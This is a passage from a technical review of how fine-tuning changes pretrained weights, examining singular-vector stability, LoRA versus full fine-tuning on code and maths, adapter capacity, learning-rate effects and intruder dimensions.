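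The singular values barely changed either. In most of the image models they changed by less than 3% overall, and in two vision transformers by less than 0.2%, although in one model pretrained on paired images and text they changed by 77% in one matrix and 102% in another. The small changes seem unlikely to explain what the models learned during fine-tuning. The evidence still supports part of the reuse claim, which is that these fine-tuned models keep their strongest pretrained directions and depend on them. That makes wholesale rebuilding unlikely, but a small update could still add a mechanism alongside the old ones.

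### When the ranking changes

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, found almost the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions. The top singular values grew, and the top singular vectors turned nearly at right angles to their pretrained directions, while the lower ones changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning creates new, task-specific directions.

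They too compared vectors of equal rank, which can give badly misleading results. Suppose a diagonal matrix has singular values 10 and 9.9, and fine-tuning raises the second by 2%, to about 10.1. The second direction now ranks first, so both equal-rank cosines drop from 1 to 0, although fine-tuning has only re-weighted the directions. Reordering can easily make preserved vectors look new, so it could explain the low similarities that Si and colleagues found. It is very unlikely to make new vectors look preserved, so it doesn't undermine the high similarities that Yu and colleagues found.

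Reordering or mixing among the top vectors probably explains much of the result. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4,096 output singular vectors, all at right angles to one another, which together span the whole space. If vectors 101 to 4,096 don't change, the first hundred can only trade places or blend with one another, because any direction at right angles to all the lower vectors lies in the 100-dimensional space the first hundred already spanned. So if the lower vectors are as stable as Si and colleagues describe, the top ones are rearrangements or mixtures of the old ones.

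This evidence isn't conclusive, because thousands of slightly imperfect cosines could together hide a few new directions, and Si and colleagues show the similarities only in plots. A measure that ignores the order of the singular vectors would settle the question. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) defines one such score, which sums the squared cosines between each fine-tuned vector and all of the top 128 pretrained ones. Si and colleagues don't report a check like this.

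However, ranking problems cannot explain all the rotation in language models. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares whole leading subspaces and reports that supervised fine-tuning distorts them, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers leaves them almost unchanged. *ISO* (2026) matches singular vectors by rank and finds a similar contrast. The matched vectors turn only slightly under reinforcement learning, but many become nearly orthogonal under supervised fine-tuning. The paper considers tracking by rank "much less informative" in that case. Whether the leading directions survive therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

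### Putting the old singular values back

If fine-tuning worked by re-weighting, restoring the pretrained singular values should undo it. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, tested this after continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains on billions more words from a particular domain. They trained OLMo 2 language models on mathematics, then combined the new singular vectors with the old singular values:

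$$\widetilde W = U_{\text{maths}}\, \Sigma_{\text{pretrained}}\, V_{\text{maths}}^{\top}.$$

Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems did not suffer, so the model's gains must have come from changes in the vectors.

He and Cao (2025) report much the same for Qwen models in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*. They replaced an instruction-tuned model's singular values with those of its pretrained version, multiplied by a constant. Its GSM8K score rose from 85.1% to 85.6%, though it lost about four points on a harder maths test. When they instead used singular values from a different pretrained model of the same shape, both scores fell to zero. The model therefore depends on the relative sizes of its singular values, which fine-tuning had hardly changed.

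These results seem to conflict with the BERT swaps, in which Yu and colleagues restored the leading vectors with little loss. The models and training differ, but both findings can hold even within one model if the learned changes lie in the lower-ranked vectors, or in small rotations spread over many of them. In either case, "old directions with new weights" does not accurately describe full fine-tuning.

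Turned vectors don't necessarily represent anything new. Borodin and colleagues found the largest changes near peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values are almost equal. A tiny update turns vectors the most there, whatever the model has learned. They compare each vector with its best match as well as with the vector at the same position in the spectrum, which accounts for reordering but not for blending. If two equally strong directions mix evenly, the best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, even though the pair still spans the same plane. Fine-tuning on general text, the domain closest to the original training data, turned the vectors least and fine-tuning on mathematics turned them most, but the general-text updates were also the smallest.

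He and Cao make a stronger claim, that the rotation shared by a matrix's input and output singular vectors encodes what the model learned. As evidence, they observe that the two sets of vectors rotate almost identically, and that undoing the rotation on only one side in the attention matrices drops accuracy to 0%. But where singular values are close together, any small update, even random noise, rotates both sides almost identically. The drop in accuracy is also unsurprising, because undoing the rotation on one side can ruin a matrix that has barely changed. In the earlier example, where two directions swapped ranks without moving, restoring the old order on one side alone would connect each input to the wrong output.

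Borodin and colleagues also tested whether the rotated parts matter by resetting individual attention heads to their pretrained state. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they could reset up to 60% of the heads without a significant loss, and resetting about 15% raised maths accuracy by up to 4%. In the released 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, maths accuracy still improved when they reset every head. How far a head's vectors had rotated predicted its importance little better than chance, but the prediction improved when they subtracted the rotation that general text produced in the same head. Much of the rotation in attention was evidently unnecessary for the new skill, at least in this model family.

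### Sorting models into reuse and relearning

Turkoglu and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by comparing subspaces. Let $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top k output and input vectors of the pretrained matrix, and $\tilde U_k$ and $\tilde V_k$ those of the fine-tuned one. Their Spectral Stability Index is

$$\text{SSI}_k = \frac{1}{2k}\left(\lVert U_k^{\top}\tilde U_k\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V_k^{\top}\tilde V_k\rVert_F^2\right).$$

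Each term adds up the squared cosines between every old vector and every new one, so reordering or blending vectors within the top k doesn't change it. Identical subspaces score 1. At the paper's setting of k = 32, unrelated subspaces in a 1,024-dimensional space score about 0.03. The second index, the Effective Rank of Adaptation (ERA), is the effective rank of the update divided by its largest possible value, $\min(m,n)$.

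Strong performance with a high SSI, a low ERA and a small weight change suggests reuse, while a low SSI and a high ERA suggest that the model has relearned.

DINOv3, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, fits the first description when fine-tuned to label the pixels of everyday scenes in the VOC dataset. Its SSI was 0.998 in attention layers and 0.999 in MLP layers, and its ERA was 0.048 and 0.065, respectively. Five models pretrained on satellite data, each fine-tuned on three mapping tasks, had an average SSI of about 0.60. Their average ERA was 0.60 in attention layers and 0.71 in MLP layers.

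Those groups did different tasks, so Turkoglu and colleagues also trained both on the same satellite and aerial images, with the same colour channels and output layer. A larger DINOv3 beat every satellite model on both accuracy and SSI, even though the images should have favoured the satellite models. Its SSI was 0.972 on one task and 0.755 on the other. SSI depends on the task and the training set-up as well as the model, including the learning rate. For AnySat, one of the satellite models, lower learning rates preserved more of the old subspaces but slightly reduced accuracy.

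The two indices can also support opposite conclusions. MMEarth, a convolutional satellite model, kept an SSI of at least 0.944 while its updates had an ERA above 0.82. An update can evidently spread over most of the available directions while leaving the strongest ones in place. A high SSI sometimes means that the model hasn't learned enough. When Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder pretrained on radar images to work with optical ones, it kept much of its structure but scored only 40.7, compared with 63.6 for its optical counterpart.

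To connect the index to what the models compute, the paper measured how much fine-tuning changed which image patches have similar features. Models with a higher SSI kept more of these similarities, with a correlation of 0.92. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task and only five models. With so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99.

Their control for update size is more informative. For a crop-classification task called TimeMatch, they replaced each update with random noise of the same Frobenius norm. Average SSI was 0.67 in attention layers and 0.72 in MLP layers with the noise, but only 0.39 and 0.37 with the real updates. The real updates therefore disturbed the pretrained basis more than their size alone explains. Random noise is spread evenly, so little of it falls on the leading directions, whereas training evidently concentrated its changes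 there. The updates were very large, though, with norms averaging almost 90% of those of the pretrained weights, so the result may not carry over to the small updates that Yu and colleagues studied.

### Training only the singular values

A low SSI shows that fine-tuning moved the leading directions, but not that it needed to move them. Turkoglu and colleagues tested whether the movement was necessary using singular value fine-tuning, which freezes every singular vector and trains only the singular values and the task's output layer. Unlike Yu and colleagues' k × k block, this method cannot connect an input direction to a different output direction. It trains less than 0.1% of the parameters in the five main satellite models.

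The table gives the average scores. TimeMatch uses accuracy, and the other tasks use the overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100. The SSI values come from full fine-tuning.

| Task | SSI, attention / MLP | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Singular values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, everyday scenes (DINOv3 only) | 0.998 / 0.999 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| MADOS, marine pollution | 0.765 / 0.815 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
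| PASTIS, crop mapping | 0.544 / 0.535 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| FLAIR-2, aerial land cover | 0.487 / 0.469 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| BraDD, deforestation by radar | 0.530 / 0.556 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 54.8 |
| TimeMatch, crop classification | 0.388 / 0.366 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

Training only the singular values, with the singular vectors fixed, averages 42.3 across MADOS, PASTIS and FLAIR-2, compared with 44.5 for full fine-tuning. On BraDD it scores higher than full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning rotated the leading subspaces heavily. The clearest case is CROMA, a satellite model, on PASTIS, where full fine-tuning scored 37.2 and training only the singular values scored 36.8. The scores were this close even though full fine-tuning reduced CROMA's SSI to 0.24 in attention layers and 0.28 in MLP layers, which looks like thorough relearning.

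This is the best evidence for reuse in this section. It shows that the pretrained directions were nearly sufficient for the task, even in models where full fine-tuning had rotated away from many of them, so rotation doesn't prove that a task needed new directions. Sufficiency is also limited evidence, because full fine-tuning may have reached a similar score in a different way, and changing the directions' strengths can occasionally create a new computation, as the threshold example in the previous section showed.

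On TimeMatch, the old directions were apparently not enough, and singular-value training finished 18 points behind. The gap also appeared in Tessera, a model only 128 units wide whose subspaces were not heavily rotated. Its SSI was 0.72 in attention and 0.84 in MLP layers, but its score fell from 87.9% to 72.6% when only its singular values could change. A high SSI therefore doesn't guarantee that re-weighting the old directions would have been enough.

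Part of the 18-point gap may come from the learning rate, because Turkoglu and colleagues used the same one for all three methods on TimeMatch. For singular-value training, they needed ten times that rate for one model on PASTIS and used fifty times that rate for DINOv3 on VOC. But LoRA, which can introduce new directions, reached 79.7% at the same untuned rate, so some of the gap probably reflects directions that the pretrained matrices lacked.

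## The case for construction from code and mathematics training

The best-known argument for construction resembles the one from TimeMatch, but with a cap on the update's rank instead of frozen singular vectors. Suppose a model can learn a hard new domain when all its weights are free to change, but not when the update is limited to a low rank. Strengthening existing features should take only a few directions, so the domain seems to need new structure that re-weighting can't supply.

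The argument rests mainly on experiments by Biderman and colleagues, although they don't themselves draw this conclusion about mechanisms. One problem is that re-weighting doesn't always produce a low-rank update. Making every entry of W 10% larger gives the update 0.1W, which has the same rank as W. A rank-capped model can also fall short for reasons unrelated to new structure, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and most of the later research concerns those reasons.

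### Teaching code and mathematics to Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights, in two ways. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. For instruction tuning, they used question-and-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and went through each set up to 16 times. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on every attention and MLP matrix.

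They measured learning with GSM8K and with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model must write a Python function that passes hidden tests. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, so a higher score means the model kept more of its earlier ability. The table gives the best score on the new domain and this average at the end of training.

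| Training | Test | Full: best score | LoRA, r = 256: best score | Full: retained | LoRA, r = 256: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.517 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Maths, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

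A rank-256 adapter was enough for instruction tuning, but in continued pretraining it fell further behind full fine-tuning as the amount of data grew. It needed 20 billion tokens of code to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion, and lower ranks did worse. In maths, the model scored 0.145 before training, and the rank-16 adapter never raised that above 0.165.

The code gap is only about six HumanEval problems, though full fine-tuning led at all eight checkpoints. The maths gap is nearly 120 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which is much harder to explain by chance.

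Lower ranks also trailed when Biderman and colleagues used instruction tuning for code. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 0.358, rank 64 scored 0.417 and full fine-tuning scored 0.470. In maths, rank 64 scored 0.624, close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks work better there because maths problems in English are closer to the pretraining data. That explanation would suit the construction reading, since a more foreign domain should need more new structure. But the web pages about maths were also mostly English, and training on them caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. Yet the larger of the two gaps in continued pretraining came from training on these pages. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but distance from the pretraining data doesn't obviously predict how much a rank cap hurts performance.

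The gap disappeared on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad instruction dataset that includes conversation, science, maths and code. The best LoRA model scored 0.335 on GSM8K, and the best fully fine-tuned model scored 0.324. LoRA reached its best score after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning took two.

### What the forgetting scores add

In code training, LoRA preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. When full fine-tuning reached its best HumanEval score under instruction tuning, its score for retained ability had fallen to 0.446, while the rank-256 LoRA adapter with nearly the same HumanEval score still had 0.631. One possible explanation is that full fine-tuning built new machinery on top of the old, and that LoRA's rank cap prevented this.

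Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a less interesting explanation in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*: full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same maths instruction data at many learning rates. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the best learning rate for the new task, Biderman and colleagues' pattern reappeared.

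This undermines the general claim that low rank protects old abilities. It is a weaker rebuttal on code, because Liu and colleagues' only code experiments used GPT-2, a far smaller model, and Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off in maths instruction tuning. Rank may also be the wrong property to examine, since Shuttleworth and colleagues link forgetting to intruder dimensions.

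The maths pretraining runs are also hard to explain by overwriting. Full fine-tuning finished nine points ahead of LoRA on GSM8K, but the two scored about the same on retaining earlier abilities, so the additional learning did not erase those abilities.

### High-rank updates

Biderman and colleagues also decomposed the updates that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. After only 250 million tokens, the 90% energy rank was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with further training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. For one 4096 × 4096 query matrix, capturing 90% of the update's energy required more than 1,500 directions.

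They suggest that this may explain some of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The timing makes a simple version of that explanation unlikely, because the updates had a high rank well before LoRA's cap on rank made much difference. After a quarter of a billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 0.152 on HumanEval and the rank-16 adapter scored 0.143. High rank also occurs in the kind of training where LoRA does best, as in Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen model.

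Low-rank solutions may still exist. Biderman and colleagues write only that the result "shows that they are not typically found". They also note that adding weak random noise to a matrix produces similar spectra.

### Whether the adapters ran out of room

A rank cap also limits how many numbers LoRA can train, so a low-rank adapter might be too small to hold what is in the data. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the fullest version of this explanation.

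Its estimate takes two figures. Earlier experiments with synthetic facts found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. A language model also typically needs about one bit to encode each token of text, so the number of tokens in a dataset is a rough upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. For Biderman and colleagues' adapters, the first figure gives these capacities:

| LoRA rank | Trainable numbers in Llama-2-7B | Capacity at 2 bits each |
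|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.28 billion bits |

Twenty billion tokens carry up to 20 billion bits, far more than any of these adapters can hold. The instruction sets carry at most 73 and 103 million bits, which a rank-256 adapter can easily hold. The estimate therefore correctly predicts a gap in continued pretraining and none at rank 256 in instruction tuning, without referring to mechanisms.

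Limited storage alone can't explain why the rank-64 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by five points on code instruction tuning after four passes. The adapter had room for more than four times the information in the data, so either the rank itself was too low or the adapter was training less efficiently.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each. They used two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and measured the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the training text. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then kept learning, but more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

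The two-bit figure came from networks trained in full. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) checked it for adapters by training them to memorise strings of 64 random tokens. Each string carries exactly 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by storing it. In a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable number.

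Tan and colleagues also replaced the pretrained model with a randomly initialised one. At first the adapter stored much less, but only because the random model couldn't produce confident predictions. Once they added a single trainable number to scale the outputs, adapters stored slightly more on the random model than on the pretrained one, even at rank 1. A random network has no mechanisms to reuse, so low-rank updates can put new information into a model. A memorised string is not a mechanism in the full sense, but the result still counts against treating low rank as proof of reuse.

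In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), facts behave much like random strings. The paper reports that an adapter's capacity for knowledge grows with rank and that a fixed-rank adapter saturates as the load increases. It also found that lower ranks can store more per trainable parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found the opposite, so exactly how much an adapter can store at a given rank probably depends on the material.

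### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

In its most striking result, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with reinforcement learning, and a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had included material meant to improve its maths. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. The models all began writing longer solutions, in which they checked their work and went back to correct mistakes.

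A plausible reason is that the rewards carry little information compared with the size of the adapter. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per reward, that is at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trainable numbers. They limit the argument to policy gradient methods, the standard family of algorithms for this kind of training, because other forms of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each attempt.

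Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training on the same material needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on three-digit addition and found that, at equal accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information about the particular training examples.

The skill under test was the same each time, so the size of adapter a model needs must depend partly on how much incidental detail the training method makes it learn. A small adapter that fails at supervised maths training may have lacked the capacity for that detail, so its failure doesn't show that the model has to construct new machinery to do maths.

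The success of rank 1 does support reuse, though mostly because of how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns nothing if none of them earns a reward. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by planting secret numbers in the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed them. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from something the model can already do occasionally. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge for GSM8K was already in the model and that training changed only its style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. That seems reasonable for school maths, but reinforcement learning could also build a new mechanism gradually from partial successes, and nobody in these studies looked inside the models to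 check.

### Learning rates and the cost of training a product

Even an adapter with enough capacity may train badly. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues found the same ratio in their instruction-tuning sweeps. In continued pretraining on code, however, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods, and in maths they gave LoRA four times the rate of full fine-tuning. They say they swept learning rates exhaustively, but the sweeps in their appendix cover only instruction tuning. Some of the gap between the two methods on code could therefore come from the learning rate, although higher rates may have been unstable over such long runs.

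Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on maths with a rank-128 adapter, changing only the learning rate. Accuracy was 6.9% at the lowest rate, 20.5% at the best rate, and zero at ten times the best rate. Of the 64 earlier papers on LoRA methods that they examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of ten LoRA methods also gives direct evidence on whether rank limits LoRA. One of the methods, GraLoRA, divides a matrix into a k × k grid of blocks and gives each block its own small adapter. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that GraLoRA's updates can have k times the rank of ordinary LoRA's with the same number of trainable parameters. If rank were the limit, GraLoRA should do clearly better. When Lee and colleagues tuned all ten methods on Qwen3-0.6B, GraLoRA came first,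 but it beat the worst method by less than one percentage point. Ye and colleagues had reported gains from a similar block design, so careful tuning may remove much of the apparent benefit of extra rank. However, Lee and colleagues ran this test at rank 128 on a small model, where ordinary LoRA may already have had all the rank it needed.

There is also a mathematical reason why LoRA trains differently. Let G be the gradient for the full matrix. Ignoring constants, a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

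$$-G \quad \text{in full fine-tuning, and by} \quad -\left(GA^{\top}A + BB^{\top}G\right) \quad \text{in LoRA.}$$

The LoRA step has rank at most 2r, and it is larger along directions that A and B already emphasise. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) argues that the information lost in this compressed gradient can lead training to a worse solution. The distortion remains even when r is large enough to remove the rank cap, because the step still depends on the current A and B.

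*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) tested what happens without the cap. Ma trained adapters with ranks up to four times the width of the matrix on DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, using 5,000 pictures, a fifth of them mislabeled. A full-rank adapter can express any update that full fine-tuning can, but it still did worse than training the same matrices directly. The adapters first matched direct training, within a preset margin, at three times full rank, with four times as many trainable weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, they did worse than direct training at every rank tested.

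So part of LoRA's disadvantage can persist even when rank is not limited. It is uncertain how large this effect is in ordinary fine-tuning, because the wrong labels change what counts as success. On DeiT-Tiny, the rank-1 adapter beat direct training by a wide margin, presumably because it was too small to memorise those labels.

In a related result, Thinking Machines Lab found that larger batches (more examples per training step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank didn't help. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which LoRA adapts more slowly early on but reaches a similar final error. That would fit the extra passes that Biderman and colleagues' adapters needed over Tülu-v2-mix.

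The choice of layers also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-256 adapter on only the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on only the MLP matrices, although the two had almost the same number of trainable weights. Tan and colleagues found that MLP adapters also store more random text. This can explain poor results in studies that adapted only attention, but not the gap Biderman and colleagues found, because they adapted every matrix.

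### Results on newer models

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from the AI company Baseten, is the widest recent comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. It covers nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four sets of customer data. LoRA never had a lower loss than full fine-tuning in the 72 matched comparisons, but at rank 64 it achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average gap between the two shrank from 0.008 nats (a unit of loss) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. Raising the rank from 64 to 128 improved the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

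The gap is consistent but tiny, and more rank barely reduces it, so it looks more like a drawback of training with LoRA than a missing mechanism. But the test was easy for LoRA. Each run used only 5,000 examples, and a language model had drafted the answers, so they were probably close to what the models could already write.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) provides less favourable evidence. A rank-8 adapter did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two sets of hard programming problems, and the paper suggests that the adapter couldn't make large enough changes. At rank 8, too little capacity, too low a rank or a poor learning rate could each produce that result.

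None of these newer comparisons repeats the 20-billion-token training that produced the clearest gap in 2024. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA underperforms in such conditions, so the disagreement is about the cause.

### Telling a lack of room from a missing mechanism

A benchmark gap can't show by itself whether a model built something new. Training on billions of tokens of Python lets a model memorise a great deal, such as the names and arguments of thousands of library functions. It may also teach the model new computations, such as tracking a variable through nested loops. A model that lacks either will fail HumanEval problems, and we can't tell from the score which one is missing.

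An experiment could separate the two with two artificial tasks. In a facts task, the model would learn random numbers assigned to invented names. This takes a known amount of storage but little new computation, because pretrained models can already answer simple questions about names. In a rule task, the model would learn an invented rule for transforming strings of digits in several interdependent steps. The rule would take only a few lines to write down. The test would use strings that weren't in the training data, so memorising examples wouldn't help. The researchers would first confirm that the pretrained model can't follow the rule even when the prompt explains it.

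They would then compare full fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, with a GraLoRA-style adapter that has a higher rank but no more trainable numbers, and with a full-rank adapter like Ma's. Each method would need its own learning-rate sweep. The possible causes of a gap predict different results:

| Cause of LoRA's shortfall | Facts task | Rule task |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trainable numbers | Gap appears as facts are added and shrinks with more trainable numbers | Little or no gap |
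| Rank too low for the computation | Little gap while the facts fit | Gap shrinks when rank rises, even with no more trainable numbers |
| Poor optimisation | Gap possible even with few facts | Gap remains at full rank |

If raising the rank closed the gap on the rule task, that would be the best evidence yet for the construction argument. The researchers would still need to confirm it by ablation, because re-weighting can also require high rank.

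Researchers should run the same test on any low-rank adapter that learns the rule. Rank 1 is especially convenient because each adapted matrix then adds a single output direction, and one number gives its strength at each position in the text. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses this property to read the activity of an adapter trained on 1,000 worked reasoning examples. If a rank-1 adapter learned the rule through a computation that the pretrained model lacked, fine-tuning would have built a new mechanism with an update of the lowest possible non-zero rank.

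## The case for construction from intruder dimensions

The experiments on code and mathematics tested for construction indirectly, through what rank-capped models failed to learn. Intruder dimensions are a more visible sign of construction. They are leading singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues first described them in a 2024 paper, later presented at NeurIPS 2025. They found intruder dimensions in many models trained with LoRA and almost none in fully fine-tuned models.

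Shuttleworth and colleagues mainly claim that intruders cause forgetting, and they don't go as far as treating an intruder as evidence of a new mechanism. Two other points complicate the case for construction. Models can learn the same tasks about as well without intruders, and "new" has a weaker meaning here than it seems to.

### Finding intruders

To look for intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues compute the SVD of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They take the k strongest output vectors of the fine-tuned matrix and compare each one with every output vector of the pretrained matrix. A fine-tuned vector $y_j$ is an intruder if

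$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \varepsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the pretrained vectors and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. They then add up the intruders over all the matrices in the model. Their written definition leaves out the absolute value, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the version with it, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use, is safer.

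The search covers every pretrained vector, so a change in ranking alone can't create an intruder dimension. Such a change could produce a low similarity in Si and colleagues' comparison, which pairs vectors of equal rank. An even blend of two pretrained directions doesn't create an intruder at a threshold of ε = 0.5 either, because each blend has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both.

Shuttleworth and colleagues set k = 10 and tried a wide range of thresholds. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and also examined published instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B models and the LLaMA2-7B code and maths models from Biderman and colleagues. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently up to rank 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any in their top 10 singular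 vectors, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where a fairly modest rotation can make a vector count as an intruder.

This pattern suggests that restricting an update to low rank causes intruders, but the RoBERTa runs also varied the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α = 2r and kept α times the learning rate constant, so the rank-64 adapter trained at one sixty-fourth of the rank-1 adapter's learning rate. They found separately that higher learning rates produce more intruders, so the lower learning rate could explain some of the decline in intruders at high rank.

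The way LoRA builds its update also affects the number of strong intruders, which fell sharply when A was frozen with all its singular values equal to 1 and only B was trained. Multiplying two trained matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between strong and weak directions, which concentrates the update in a few directions. Changing the random seed made little difference, and four LoRA variants (AdaLoRA, LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA) also produced intruders.

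Xie and Alanwar repeated the comparison on newer models, with k = 10 and ε = 0.5. With rank-256 LoRA adapters, the share of weight matrices containing an intruder was 0% in OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 91% in Mistral, and 45% in Mamba, which has no attention layers. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.5% for Qwen2.5 and 0.0% for Llama 3.1. The contrast between the two methods holds on newer models, but how often LoRA produces intruders varies widely from model to model.

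### What "new" means

The word "intruder" suggests a direction from outside the pretrained matrix. In a square matrix of full rank, no such direction exists, because the pretrained output vectors already span the whole space. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, any unit vector y is a combination of them, with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} \cos^2(y, x_i) = 1.$$

Pretrained matrices typically have full rank, as Wang, Gu and Huang (2025) point out in *VeFA*, although their smallest singular values are tiny. An intruder is therefore a fairly even mixture of old directions. At ε = 0.5, every squared cosine is below 0.25, so the mixture must contain at least five old directions and usually contains many more. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that the largest cosine can be as low as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in n dimensions, when the mixture contains every old direction equally. For n = 4096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

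A random direction gets close to this minimum. The largest coordinate of a random unit vector is typically of the order of $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, according to *Delocalization of eigenvectors of random matrices. Lecture notes* (2017). With the usual constant, this becomes $\sqrt{2 \ln n / n}$, which is about 0.06 for n = 4096. Almost any direction in such a large space would therefore have a cosine near zero with every pretrained vector. An intruder is unusual because it also ranks among the ten strongest directions in its matrix.

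A mixture of old output directions can still be new in a useful sense. The pretrained matrix paired each direction in the mixture with a different input direction, while the fine-tuned matrix produces the whole mixture in response to a single input direction. This new pairing of input and output is not necessarily a new computation, since later layers might process the mixture as more of a signal they already handled.

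Unlike square matrices, some MLP matrices have more outputs than inputs, so the pretrained matrix can reach only part of the output space. Fine-tuning can add a direction outside that part, which the matrix could not have produced before. Counting intruder dimensions doesn't distinguish these new directions from mixtures of directions the matrix could already produce.

Wang and colleagues propose a different test. They take enough of the leading pretrained vectors to hold a set share of the matrix's energy, and call a fine-tuned direction an intruder if almost none of it lies in the subspace those vectors span. A blend of strong old directions no longer counts as an intruder, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "new". But the definition covers any direction that a fine-tuned matrix can output. Even a full-rank matrix that fine-tuning left unchanged would therefore contain intruders,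 because its weakest directions lie outside the leading subspace.

They also show that a cosine can be low without any change in what the network does. If two hidden neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Yet in their small example with a 2 × 2 matrix, the highest cosine between an old output vector and a new one is only about 0.74. This probably doesn't explain real intruders, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and there is no obvious reason it would shuffle neurons. Still, cosines alone can't establish that a layer has a new function.

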